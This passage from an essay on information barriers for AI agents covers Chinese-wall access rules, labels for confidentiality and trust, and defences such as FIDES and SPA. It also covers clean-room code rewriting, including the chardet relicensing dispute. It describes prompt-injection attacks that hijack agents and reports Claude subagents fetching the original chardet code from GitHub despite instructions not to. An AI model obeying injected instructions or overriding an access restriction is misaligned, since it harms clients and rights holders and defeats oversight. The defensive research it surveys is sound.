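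The firm could reply that sharing weights is like having attended the same law school. Unless someone trained the model on Alder's papers, the weights contain nothing about Alder's limit, and a new session cannot draw on a colleague's memory. The framework by Siu and colleagues supports this view. They judge an action by circumstances such as the request and the permissions in force, but not by which model the agent uses, so the same action can be proper in one session and a violation in another.

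The firm has the better argument about knowledge, but only if the Birch session began without Alder's information. If the firm copies a session after it has read the minute, the copy has that information too. The argument depends on where the session's information came from, so calling the copy a new agent doesn't help the firm, and neither does switching to a different model and giving it the old one's notes.

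A sensible rule would therefore resemble the one in *Kirk*, where the court presumed that knowledge had spread through the firm but let the firm prove otherwise. A firm using separate sessions would have to show what information each session started with and could access, which is easier than proving what two lawyers said to each other. That would settle only the question of confidential information. Separate sessions, like an ethical wall, would not remove the conflict of loyalty if the firm is advising both bidders at the same time.

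## Access rules and labels that follow information

A firm that runs separate sessions still needs a rule for which files each session may open. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned financial firms' information barriers into such a rule for computers. Precision mattered because stock exchange rules on these barriers had the force of law in the United Kingdom, and a firm that enforced them properly had a defence against some criminal charges.

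Brewer and Nash made access depend on what a person had already opened, whereas military computer systems of the time gave each person a fixed clearance. They grouped all the files about one company into a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. Alder and Birch would share a class because they are both bidding for Cedar. Elm, a bank that the firm also advises, would be in a different class.

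Under the read rule, a person may open a file only if they have already opened something in the same company's dataset or have opened nothing in that conflict-of-interest class. In symbols, a person may open file r if, for every file c they have opened before,

company(c) = company(r) or class(c) ≠ class(r)

An analyst named Ortiz can therefore start with either bidder. Once she opens Alder's board minute, she can never open Birch's files, though she can still open Elm's.

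The computer has to record what everyone has opened, which helps when staff change. If the analyst on Birch's bid falls ill and the firm wants Ortiz to take over, it can first check whether she has ever opened Alder's files, which a list of current clearances would not show.

The rule also means that a class of five competing companies needs at least five analysts, and sometimes more. In Brewer and Nash's example, five analysts cover five car makers, but all of them also choose to work on the same oil company, so none of them may open a rival oil company's files.

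### Two analysts and a shared file

The read rule does not stop information from passing through a third company's files. Suppose Ortiz works on Alder and Elm, and her colleague Kemp works on Birch and Elm. Neither has opened two competitors' files, yet Ortiz could copy Alder's limit into Elm's file and Kemp could read it there.

The write rule closes this route. A person may write to a file only if the read rule lets them open it and they have not opened a confidential file from any other company's dataset.

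| Step | Read rule alone | Both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz opens Alder's board minute | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ortiz opens Elm's file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kemp opens Birch's file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ortiz writes "Alder will pay 40 million" in Elm's file | Allowed | Blocked |
| Kemp opens Elm's file | Allowed, and he sees the limit | Allowed, but the limit is not there |

This protection severely limits what people can write. Sandhu (1992) pointed out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that someone who has read two companies' files cannot write anything. Once Ortiz had opened Elm's file, she could not add a note even to Alder's.

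Sandhu thought Brewer and Nash were wrong to treat a person and the programs she runs as the same thing. The write rule can stop a malicious program from copying data with Ortiz's permissions, but it can't stop Ortiz herself from phoning Kemp. Sandhu's model therefore keeps a permanent record of what Ortiz has read, so she can never open Birch's files, but limits writing separately for each session. Ortiz can log in for Alder in the morning and for Elm in the afternoon, and her programs can write to the files of whichever client she has chosen.

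Sandhu's version suits AI agents well. He had to trust Ortiz not to carry Alder's secrets into the afternoon, whereas an agent's afternoon session contains nothing from the morning session unless the software loads it. Starting another session is also much cheaper than hiring another analyst. The firm still needs the permanent record for Ortiz, because otherwise she could run one session for Alder and another for Birch and combine the answers herself.

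### Checking the 1989 rules by machine

In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), Capozucca, Horne and colleagues rewrote the model so that software could check its proofs. To do so, they had to tighten several of the original definitions.

Brewer and Nash did not make clear whether permission to write to a file includes permission to read it. Their formal appendix suggests that it does, while Sandhu's version lets someone who has read nothing write to any file. Capozucca and colleagues could not agree on the right interpretation, so they verified both. The more permissive one would let Ortiz add her general expertise to any client's file on her first day, when she has no client secrets to leak.

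Under the model, a person can also lose a permission they already have, which Brewer and Nash left implicit. After opening Alder's minute, Ortiz may edit it. If she then opens Elm's file, she may no longer edit the minute, because she could carry Elm's information into it. Software that checked the write rule only when she began editing would miss this. Capozucca and colleagues tried a version with that flaw, and their checking program reported the violation. A correct system must either refuse to open Elm's file or withdraw her permission to edit the minute, and Capozucca and colleagues suggest warning the user first. An AI agent that opens a new document halfway through a draft needs the same check.

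The third gap was that Brewer and Nash had not defined information flow, even though their model is mainly meant to keep confidential information in its own company's dataset. Capozucca and colleagues defined a flow as a chain in which one person reads one file and writes to a second, another person reads the second and writes to a third, and so on. They then proved all four original theorems, mostly with an automatic prover called {log}, and used the proof assistant Coq for the theorem about flows.

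The proofs cover information that moves from file to file. Capozucca and colleagues left for later work the stronger question of whether secrets from two competitors could reach the same person indirectly. They also kept the original conflict-of-interest classes, which are too crude for some real conflicts. Alder may compete with Birch, and Birch with a fourth company, even though Alder and the fourth company have no conflict. A single class would wrongly put a barrier between Alder and the fourth company.

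### Labels that travel with the data

Agents often work with single sentences, numbers and search results, so access rules for whole files are too coarse. Under information-flow control, every piece of data has a label specifying who may see it, and the software passes the label on to anything derived from that data.

A label usually has a second part, called integrity, which records whether the data came from a trusted source. Agents need this because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest labels, which mark data as public or secret and as trusted or untrusted.

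When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels. As with Liu's mixed summaries, only people who may see every input may see the result. The result also counts as trusted only if every input does. Suppose an agent reads Alder's board minute, which only Alder and Ortiz may see, and Cedar's published accounts, which it found on a public website. It then drafts an email. Let R be the set of permitted readers, and let T be 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data:

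R(email) = R(minute) ∩ R(accounts) = {Alder, Ortiz} ∩ everyone = {Alder, Ortiz}

T(email) = min(T(minute), T(accounts)) = min(1, 0) = 0

Before the email goes out, ordinary software checks the email's label against the recipient and lets the agent write to Alder but not to Birch. If the firm also requires trusted content in outgoing email, the software blocks both emails, because the website might have contained an attacker's instructions.

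The email's wording doesn't affect its label. Advice to Birch to offer 41 million would get the same label as a direct quotation from the minute, so the firm doesn't have to detect that Alder's limit influenced the advice.

Labels can also cover decisions. Suppose an agent plans to email Birch "be ready to go higher" only if Alder's limit is above 45 million. Birch could then infer something about the limit even if no email arrives. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) handles this case by giving every step that depends on a condition the label of the data in that condition. The email then has Alder's label, and the system rejects the plan. Because the system checks the plan before running it, the rejection is the same whether the limit is 40 million or 50 million.

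Labels don't prevent every leak. In a tutorial on these methods, Sandhu notes that they don't control covert channels, which are indirect signals such as how long a program takes to respond.

### How labels pile up

In an ordinary program, software can trace which inputs went into each result. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, since any word in its context might affect any word it writes. A cautious system therefore has to assume that the output depends on everything in the context. Each document the agent opens can then shrink the group of people who may see its later work:

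| Document the session opens | Who may see the document | Who may see what the agent writes next |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's published accounts | Everyone | Everyone |
| Alder's board minute | Alder, Ortiz | Alder, Ortiz |
| Elm's lending plan | Elm, Ortiz, Kemp | Ortiz |
| Birch's draft offer | Birch, Kemp | Nobody |

After the third document, the agent can't send Alder anything, even a reply about a meeting date. After the fourth, nobody may see its work. Similarly, once the agent reads a single web page, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted.

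Blocking the fourth document is right, because Alder and Birch are competitors. The damage from the third is harder to justify, because Alder and Elm have no conflict and most of what the agent writes to Alder may have nothing to do with Elm's plan. The firm can start a new session for each task, but a single task may need both documents.

### Planning without reading the data

One way to stop labels from accumulating is to divide the agent into two models. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and decides what to do, but it doesn't read the documents. The second model reads them but can't use tools. The software stores each of the second model's results under a name, so the planner can write "email the summary of document 3 to Ortiz" without seeing the document or the summary. The restrictions on document 3 then apply to its summary and not to everything else the agent does.

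CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in 2025, works this way. As Girrens and Wang explain, its planner turns the user's request into a program. Each value in the program has a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which values it accepts. For example, a policy could require an account number to come from a trusted source. Such policies can be more precise than simple labels, but the system's security is limited by how well people write them.

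*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents FIDES, which keeps a running label for the planner's context and checks every tool call against it. FIDES can also hide selected data from the planner to keep the label from becoming stricter. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which attackers try to hijack the agent. They report that FIDES completed a wide range of tasks securely, with a "modest loss in utility" compared with unprotected agents.

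Microsoft (2026) has since added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature. The announcement describes confidentiality labels that are either public or private. These labels could not separate Alder from Birch, because both companies' papers are private. Microsoft's documentation also lists a user-identity label, which is closer to what an advisory firm needs, because keeping clients' information apart requires a record of whose it is.

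A planner that can't read documents is less flexible. If Alder's minute records that the board will reconsider its limit on Friday, the planner won't know to wait. Hiding the minute from the planner also doesn't make the minute safe to use for Birch. If the planner passes it to a tool that values Cedar, the valuation gets Alder's label, so the software won't send the valuation to Birch.

### What SPA's checks cost

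SPA applies the same approach to agents that keep results from one request to the next. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and ordinary software checks the labels at every step. If a step would give a tool data it isn't allowed to receive, the whole request fails. The planner can't try again, because repeated attempts would let it adjust the plan until the software accepted it.

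SPA saves results with their labels. When the user makes another request, the planner sees a description of each saved result, such as "valuation of Cedar, in millions", but not the figure. If the plan uses a saved result, the software restores its original label. A summary also gets the label of the text it summarises, so nobody can remove a restriction by having a model rewrite the document.

The planner does receive a record of earlier requests in the session. If someone had typed Alder's limit into one of them, the planner could copy it into a new plan, and SPA would give it the new request's label. Girrens and Wang designed SPA to resist attacks from outside content and assume that the user's requests are trustworthy. An advisory firm would therefore still need separate sessions for Alder and Birch.

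Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with GPT-5.4 nano. They also created AgentDojo-MQ, a version that splits each task into two to five linked requests. They measured how often the agent completed its tasks when not under attack, and how often attackers succeeded in 949 other runs, in which the attackers knew which tools the task required.

| Test | Attack success without label checks | Attack success with label checks | Task success without label checks | Task success with label checks |
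|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 0.4% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Linked requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

Writing the plan in advance had already defeated almost every attack, so the label checks had few left to stop. With single requests, the checks reduced successful attacks from four to zero. With linked requests, AgentDojo counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the agent's plan.

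The loss of useful work was much larger. Label checks stopped about 53% of the single-request runs and about 45% of the linked ones. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the lost task success to checks on untrustworthy data, not to confidentiality checks. Many ordinary tasks use outside information to do something important, such as paying an invoice with the account number in a supplier's email. A strict integrity rule forbids that payment even when the email is genuine.

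A barrier that only kept clients' secrets apart would probably interfere with an agent's work less than these figures suggest, since it would not need to reject an action just because some of the information came from a website. But AgentDojo tests whether attackers can hijack an agent, not whether the agent can serve two rival clients, so these results don't directly measure how much such a barrier would interfere.

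Another comparison better shows how much hiding saved results from the planner reduces task success. Without label checks, showing the planner those results raised success on linked requests from 62.5% to 65.9%. Success rose by 25 percentage points in banking but fell by 20 in travel, which had only 20 tasks. With label checks on, the agent's later plans still retrieved the right result in 89.9% of the cases where an earlier request had saved one.

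### Estimating what influenced the output

Labels treat everything in the context as an influence. NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent*, instead tries to estimate which information actually had an effect. It works from a log after the agent has finished:

1. It traces where each piece of information entered the agent's context, including information that passed through memory between sessions.
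2. When the agent has made a sensitive tool call, such as sending an email, NeuroTaint looks for text copied from the source.
3. It compares meanings as well, in case the agent paraphrased the source.
4. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call.

The last step resembles the non-interference test of changing 40 to 50, but it uses a model to predict what would happen instead of running the agent again.

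The researchers built 400 test scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from an outside source was supposed to reach or influence a sensitive tool call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. The paper summarises the results with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

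where precision is the share of alarms that were correct and recall is the share of real cases detected. NeuroTaint scored 0.928 and FIDES 0.522.

This comparison favours NeuroTaint, whose developers built the benchmark around the kinds of influence it was designed to detect. FIDES is meant to stop risky actions before they happen, so it may reasonably block a call that secret information could have influenced, even if the information had no effect. On two older benchmarks of unsafe behaviour, the systems scored almost the same.

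NeuroTaint also works too late to stop an email, so it is better suited to audits. Most of its 13 misses involved information that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or used again in a later session. Advice to bid 41 million might be even harder to detect. If the report relied on recent sales of similar companies, it could have little in common with Alder's minute. Detection would then depend on the last step, where the model would have to predict that the agent would otherwise have recommended 38 million. NeuroTaint did detect 37 of 40 cases that depended on this step, but in the paper's main example the source made the agent use a different tool, which is a much more obvious change.

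### Who may lift a label

Sometimes information ought to cross the barrier. Suppose Alder wants to borrow from Elm and asks the firm to tell the bank its limit. The software blocks the email because Elm isn't one of the minute's permitted readers. Declassification is an authorised decision to relax a label so that information may cross the barrier, much as wall crossing lets a bank bring an analyst into a confidential deal. Here, an authorised person would approve releasing one figure to Elm for the loan, and the system would record the approval before sending the email.

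Declassification is a deliberate exception to non-interference, so the test of changing 40 to 50 has to allow for it. Let d(s) be the information that Alder has agreed to release when its limit is s. The requirement becomes

if d(s) = d(s′), then A(s, x) = A(s′, x)

Suppose Alder lets the firm tell Cedar's owners only whether Alder can pay at least 30 million. The answer is "yes" whether the most Alder can pay is 40 million or 50 million, so everything else the agent tells them must also be the same in both cases. If the most Alder can pay is 20 million, the answer is "no", and the agent's output may change.

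Brewer and Nash allowed a more general kind of release, in which anyone could read "sanitized" information, with the source company disguised. They warned that this works only if there is enough data to stop readers from working out the source. Data from two bidders would not be enough. If the firm published their average limit as 42 million, Birch could use its own limit of 44 million to calculate that Alder's was 2 × 42 − 44 = 40 million.

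Deciding who may approve a release is harder. In SPA, whoever deploys the system sets its labels and the rules for each tool, and the software treats them as correct. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that mistakes in these settings could let unsafe plans through. To recover some of the lost task success, they also suggest treating particular pieces of untrusted data as trusted after an explicit check.

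The firm can reasonably make that decision about a supplier's account number, because a mistake will usually cost the firm its own money. Releasing Alder's limit is different, because Alder bears the loss and, as the owner of the information, has the right to consent or refuse.

A system could reflect this by recording an owner on every label and letting each owner lift only its own restriction. If a report used both Alder's minute and Elm's lending plan, Alder's approval alone would not be enough to release it. The approval should specify the text, the recipient and the purpose, so that permission to tell Elm about the limit doesn't become permission to tell other lenders. The system would also have to confirm that the approval came from Alder. An email in the agent's context containing the words "Alder agrees" could have come from anyone, including Birch, so untrusted data must never be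 able to trigger a release.

Someone at the firm will probably still be able to override these controls. If an administrator adds Birch to the permitted readers of Alder's minute, the software will let the agent email Birch the limit and will record the release as approved, even though Alder never approved it. Alder could use that record as evidence against the firm.

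## Clean-room rewriting by coding agents

In a clean-room rewrite, one team describes the original program and another rebuilds it without seeing its code. Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, can now do both teams' work in days. But they also make it harder to tell whether the rebuilder has been exposed to the original code, because an agent may have learned it in training.

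### Two sessions in place of two teams

A company could give the two jobs to separate sessions:

1. The first session reads the original program, runs it and writes a specification of what it does.
2. A reviewer removes copied code, comments and any names that compatible programs don't need. The reviewer may be a lawyer, another model or both.
3. The company discards the first session and starts a second one in an empty folder, with only the specification and some tests. It has no access to the original, the first session's notes or the internet.
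4. The second session writes the code. If a test fails, it learns which input gave the wrong result, and any questions go through the reviewer.
5. The company keeps the specification, the tests and a log of everything that either session read.

*Launder-Bench* (2026), which tests whether detectors can spot rewritten code, automates a similar procedure. An agent reads a project, extracts a description of its behaviour and builds a new project with the source hidden. If the new code fails to run or contains names leaked from the original, the software sends it back for a limited number of repairs. The check for names is useful because a distinctive name in the new code presumably came through the description or from the model's training, but removing the name doesn't remove any other material that came the same way.

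A big advantage of this arrangement over a human clean room is that the company can inspect what the builder has read. Altai could not do that with Claude Arney, the programmer who secretly brought his old employer's source code with him. But most people who use coding agents don't separate the jobs. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) explains that the agent that writes the new code can also read the original if it is public or in the agent's workspace.

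### The rewriting of chardet

Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, so that other programs can read it. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006, as a port of Mozilla's encoding detector, under the LGPL licence. Anyone may use and change LGPL code, but modified versions must keep the same licence, an arrangement known as copyleft. Pilgrim withdrew from the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard took over maintenance the following year.

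The chardet library has over 130 million downloads a month, according to Blanchard's *chardet rewrite controversy*. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, which comes with every copy of Python, but its LGPL licence ruled this out. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes Blanchard lamenting in 2021 that he could not change the licence.

On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The new version kept the old name and worked with programs written for earlier versions. The project's *Changelog* (2026) called it a "ground-up" rewrite, 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0.

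Blanchard rewrote chardet in five days with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He produced a design document from a list of requirements, which included high accuracy, compatibility with the old version and no code under the LGPL or GPL. Claude then wrote the code in an empty project folder, with instructions not to look at the existing code, and Blanchard reviewed and tested the results.

Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that the rewrite was not a clean-room implementation, because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard agreed that there had been no strict separation, but replied that a clean room exists only to ensure that the new code is independent, and that he could show its independence by measuring the code itself.

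### Three ways the old code could get in

Blanchard's knowledge is the most obvious source of contamination, and nobody disputes it. He had maintained chardet for over a decade, wrote the specification, and reviewed all the code. His position was worse than that of James Williams, who wrote Altai's specification after discussing the copied code but never looked at the rival's source. Blanchard says having Claude write the code kept his habits out of it. That may be true of individual lines, but his knowledge could still have shaped the design. He has published the design document and its history, so outsiders can at least check what he passed on.

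The second source is the files that Claude opened. Blanchard told Pilgrim that he had started with no access to the old source tree. Willison noticed that the published plan nevertheless referred to one of the old files, and Blanchard later went through the transcripts and listed every occasion on which Claude had read old code or tried to:

| Date | What Claude tried to read | Who wanted it | Result |
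|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | The folder holding the old code | Claude | Blanchard refused permission |
| 25 February | A list of encodings by era | Blanchard | Claude reused the classifications |
| 25 February | A training script and a table of languages | Blanchard | Claude reused data and character substitutions |
| 26 February | The opening file of two old releases | Claude, for a speed comparison Blanchard requested | Claude took the names and types of parameters |
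| 27 February | The main detector file, all 567 lines | Claude | Claude took settings, a table of names and default behaviour |

The last entry is the most serious. Claude had handed part of the job to subagents (extra sessions that it starts itself), and they fetched the file from GitHub despite the instruction not to look at the old code. Blanchard had moved the new project away from the folder with his old copy, but the same code was still available online.

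This record is strong evidence because it consists of transcripts rather than anyone's memory. It also makes Claude's reading of the old files look less serious. Claude had finished the detection engine two days before it read the main detector file, so that file could not have shaped the engine's first version. Blanchard found no sign that Claude ever opened the old files that did the detection. He also says he wrote nearly all the code in the files Claude did read, including 510 lines of the main detector file, compared with 32 by Pilgrim.

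Training data is the third source. Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet from memory, without searching the web, and it described in detail how the old program tracked sequences of bytes and compared character frequencies. It also left out several components, got a formula wrong and invented names for steps that have no names in the code. Willison points out that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm what Claude's training data contained, but the description leaves little doubt that Claude had learned the design. The description doesn't show how much that knowledge influenced the new version. The direct test would be to repeat the rewrite with an equally capable model that had never learned anything about chardet, much as NEC had an engineer write microcode without seeing Intel's.

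### What a similarity of 1.29% means

Blanchard's best-known evidence came from JPlag, a program that teachers use to detect plagiarism. JPlag ignores layout and variable names, converts each program into a sequence of tokens that represent its structure, and looks for matching runs. If two programs have a and b tokens, of which m match, it reports

average similarity = 2m / (a + b)

maximum similarity = m / min(a, b)

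In his reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard gave a maximum similarity of 1.29% between version 7.0.0 and the previous release. He later published a fuller set of comparisons, in which the figure was 1.30%:

| Versions compared | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
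| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The average can be misleading. Version 6.0.0 scored only 3.30% against its predecessor, although Blanchard says its detection code was unchanged and that it was still a derivative work. He had added so much other code, including about 283,000 lines of generated language models, that the matching code made up a tiny share of the total. The maximum avoids this problem because it divides by the size of the smaller program.

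The 1.30% consists of three matches totaling 47 tokens. One is a block of import statements, another sets up command-line options, and the last pairs a list of language codes with some unrelated settings. None looks like copied work. Another tool, Copydetect, found a 59% match in one file, but that file has three lines and most Python packages contain something like it. Copydetect also found that the old and new detectors shared a table of equivalent encodings and a method of counting empty bytes. Blanchard argues that anyone solving the problem would need both.

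So Claude probably didn't copy much of the old code line by line. But a program can derive from another without sharing much of its text. Corbet gives the example of a model that translates chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. A detector would find little similarity, though most people would still call the translation derived. In Blanchard's own figures, the similarity score also fell to about 44% for version 3.0.0, even though that version mainly tidied up names and added a few features.

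Detectors may not improve quickly enough to close this gap. *Same Same But Different* (2025) tested a new defence against attempts to disguise copied programs. The defence worked well when someone had inserted useless code or reorganised the program, but made no significant difference when an AI had rewritten it. However, AI rewriting was a less reliable disguise than the other methods.

Blanchard's stronger argument is about the program's structure, which courts examine under the *Altai* test. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping a running score. Version 7.0.0 passes text through 12 stages, each of which either gives an answer or eliminates possibilities. Blanchard also found that detectors by Google, IBM and a Firefox developer used similar basic techniques. This supports his claim that programmers arrive at these solutions because of the problem itself, though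 IBM's detector drew on the same Mozilla research as chardet.

A comparison with old versions of chardet can't detect material taken from anywhere else. The developers of charset-normalizer, a rival library, complain that some of their main ideas appeared in chardet 7 without acknowledgment, including a comparison of encodings that used the same algorithm and threshold. Copyright generally doesn't protect ideas, so this may not matter legally. But it shows why a low similarity score against one program can't establish that a model worked independently of every program it learned from.

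### What happened to the licence

Blanchard has not gone back to the LGPL. On 24 March 2026 the project replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't even require users to credit the author, and applied the change to every earlier release of version 7. Blanchard says this avoids the question of whether anyone can own copyright in AI-generated code. The change does not answer Pilgrim's objection, because a more permissive licence does not help if the new code derives from the old. chardet's *Changelog* lists further releases under the same name, including version 7.6.0 on 14 August.

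Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that licence, since nobody had identified protected material that survived in it. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that she thinks this is probably right under copyright law. She also calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious clean-room efforts she has seen, despite its flaws.

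Other developers still had to decide whether to trust the new licence. *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade* (2026) describes a maintainer who wanted to update a package that relied on chardet but first had to consider the dispute. A proper clean room might have spared her some of that work. Corbet thinks a new name would also have caused much less controversy. Blanchard kept the old name so that existing users would get the faster version automatically.

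### The C compiler built without the internet

Anthropic used the term "clean room" more loosely in February 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, which translates C source code into instructions that a processor can run. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 of computing. The 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most test suites. Carlini calls it a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access at any point.

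Carlini's project cut off the internet, which closed one of the routes that chardet's subagents used, but it had no separate team of analysts and no reviewed specification. Carlini also gave the agents an existing compiler, GCC, to check their work. When they could not locate a fault in the Linux build, his software compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler to narrow down which files caused it. Using GCC this way is compatible with a clean room because it reveals how GCC behaves without showing its source code.

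Training data is the greater difficulty, and Carlini's post doesn't discuss it. The source code of GCC and other C compilers has been public for decades, and Claude had probably learned from some of it, as it had from chardet. Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, comparing the result to a "competent textbook implementation". That would fit a model that had learned the standard way to build a compiler, and wouldn't by itself suggest copying. The compiler also produces slower programs than GCC with all optimisations turned off, so it evidently doesn't reproduce GCC's best work.

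The programmer antirez criticised the experiment as too restrictive. He thought the agents should have had processor manuals and research papers on compilers, and that the work would still have been clean. He's right about the clean-room rule, which lets a builder read anything except the protected work and material derived from it. The internet ban kept the agents from useful documents they could properly have read but didn't remove whatever they had retained of GCC from training, so "built offline" would be a more accurate description than "clean room".

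### A strong model instructs a weaker one

If the builder's training data is the problem, a company could choose a builder trained only on permitted code, but such models tend to be weak. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (Hanmongkolchai, 2025) tested whether a stronger model could make up for this by writing instructions for the weaker one.

The test used 105 Python programs that each needed a specified change. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model with undisclosed training data, read each program and its task and inserted one set of comments explaining what to do. Each weaker model then received the commented program and made 20 attempts at the change. An attempt succeeded if the program passed all its tests.

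The table gives the percentages for the more detailed version of the tasks.

| Weaker model | Successful attempts, alone | Successful attempts, with comments | Tasks solved at least once, alone | Tasks solved at least once, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9.14 | 21.24 | 20.00 | 33.33 |
| StarCoder2 | 35.10 | 42.05 | 60.00 | 71.43 |
| Phi-4 | 54.71 | 68.67 | 73.33 | 72.38 |

Comma, whose developers had been the most careful about licences, more than doubled its success rate but still failed in nearly four out of five attempts. StarCoder2's training data also included code with no explicit licence. Microsoft has not disclosed Phi-4's training data, so its better results are weak evidence of what a clean builder could do. Gemini alone succeeded in 57.66% of attempts and solved 94.29% of the tasks at least once.

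An earlier trial showed how hard it is to know where the builder's knowledge comes from. Hanmongkolchai asked for a famous shortcut for calculating inverse square roots, which appears in the source code of the game Quake III and depends on an odd-looking constant. The stronger model, GPT-4o mini, described the constant in its comments only as "a magic number". StarCoder2 succeeded from those comments by supplying the exact constant, so the constant came from the model, not the instructions. Comma received the same comments and produced code that didn't appear to work.

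Gemini's comments could also pass text to the weaker models. In one task, these models had to check whether a password contained a special character. Gemini's comments suggested a variable name, a step-by-step method and, as an example, a string of 14 characters. In the sample outputs, all three weaker models used exactly that name, method and string. Working alone, Phi-4 and Comma had written quite different code, while StarCoder2 had used the same method with a different variable name and list of characters. Nobody could claim copyright in a list of punctuation marks, but comments could pass on a longer piece of protected code in the same way.

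A reviewer is still needed when the work moves to a cleaner model, because the strong model may have learned protected code in training and put its structure into the instructions, even if it never opens the original during the job. The reviewer would then have to recognise material from any program the strong model might have learned from, whereas a reviewer in a traditional clean room has only one original to check against. Hanmongkolchai does not claim that the method meets the legal requirements for a clean room, and notes that some supposedly permissive training data contains code that people have republished under the wrong licence.

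### Does training count as access?

Training on a program's source code seems to count as access under US copyright law, which requires only an opportunity to see or copy the work. This holds even if nothing in the model's output indicates that it remembers the code, since copying can infringe without being conscious, as George Harrison's copying of a song did. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) accepts that training can contaminate a clean room, since the model itself may be the source of the protected material.

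The counterargument is that training leaves patterns in a model, not a file it can consult. Blanchard draws this distinction when he treats code in Claude's context as a greater risk than code in its training data. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, came close to this view in *Doe v. GitHub* on 16 September 2026. Programmers had complained that the coding assistant Copilot reproduced their work without copyright notices. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Finds LLM Coding Agent Outputs Did Not Violate Digital Millenium* (2026) quotes the court describing Copilot as "learning from existing works and then creating new works based on that learning process".

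That description comes from a ruling on a narrower claim, which the programmers had brought under a law against removing copyright notices. The court held that newly generated code had no notice to remove. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* reports that the judges expressly left open whether such code infringes copyright. They also declined to consider the argument that notices were removed before training, because the programmers had forfeited it.

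Two decisions in 2025 suggested that training on copyrighted works can be fair use, a defence that permits some unauthorised copying, according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026). These rulings do not settle whether a model has had access to the code it was trained on. A programmer who lawfully reads a rival's published code has still had access to it, and the same could be true of a model.

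Blanchard mainly answers that access does not prove infringement without substantial similarity. Altai won its case over OSCAR 3.5 on this point. Blanchard also cites a case in which Connectix copied Sony's BIOS while developing a competing product. The court found fair use, which Blanchard attributes to the absence of infringing material in the finished product.

The Third Circuit took a stricter view of copying during development in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had built a legal search engine using memos that contained the text of thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points in judgments) from a rival service. ROSS's users never saw the headnotes. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that the court would excuse intermediate copying only where someone needed it to reach unprotected material. ROSS could have used the judgments, and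 "ease is not a justification for copying". The same objection might apply to an agent that reads source code to write a specification if it could have learned enough by running the program. But the court distinguished generative AI, so the decision may not apply to coding agents.

No court appears to have decided whether training counts as access when a model rewrites a program. If it does, the owner of almost any popular open-source program could easily prove access, and disputes would depend on how similar the two programs are. A company rewriting a private program would have a stronger defense, because the model is unlikely to have trained on it and a sealed session could still be clean.

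In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that AI-assisted rewrites appeared within 48 hours, and that Anthropic's copyright notices covered the direct copies but not the rewrites. When someone gives an agent the original code, there is no need to argue about whether the model saw it in training, but no court has ruled on whether the output is an independent creation. Anthropic might also struggle to prove that it owns the copyright, since Claude Code's creator has said that AI wrote all of his recent code.

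## Knowledge in the weights

Suppose the firm trains its agent on transcripts of past jobs, including some from its work for Alder. Every later session, including those for Birch, then runs on weights that Alder's papers helped shape. The firm can delete the Alder sessions, filter the agent's searches and give Birch its own memory store, but none of this changes the weights. A log of the Birch session's context would show nothing from Alder.

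The firm could previously compare two contexts to show that Alder's limit had not affected the advice. That shortcut assumed that the same model read both. Let W(s) be the weights that training produces when Alder's limit is s. The requirement is now

P(advice | x, W(40)) = P(advice | x, W(50))

and the two sides can differ even though the context x is identical. Labels don't help much either. A cautious system would have to give every answer the combined label of everything in the training data, and then hardly anyone could read the answers.

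### How much training text comes back out

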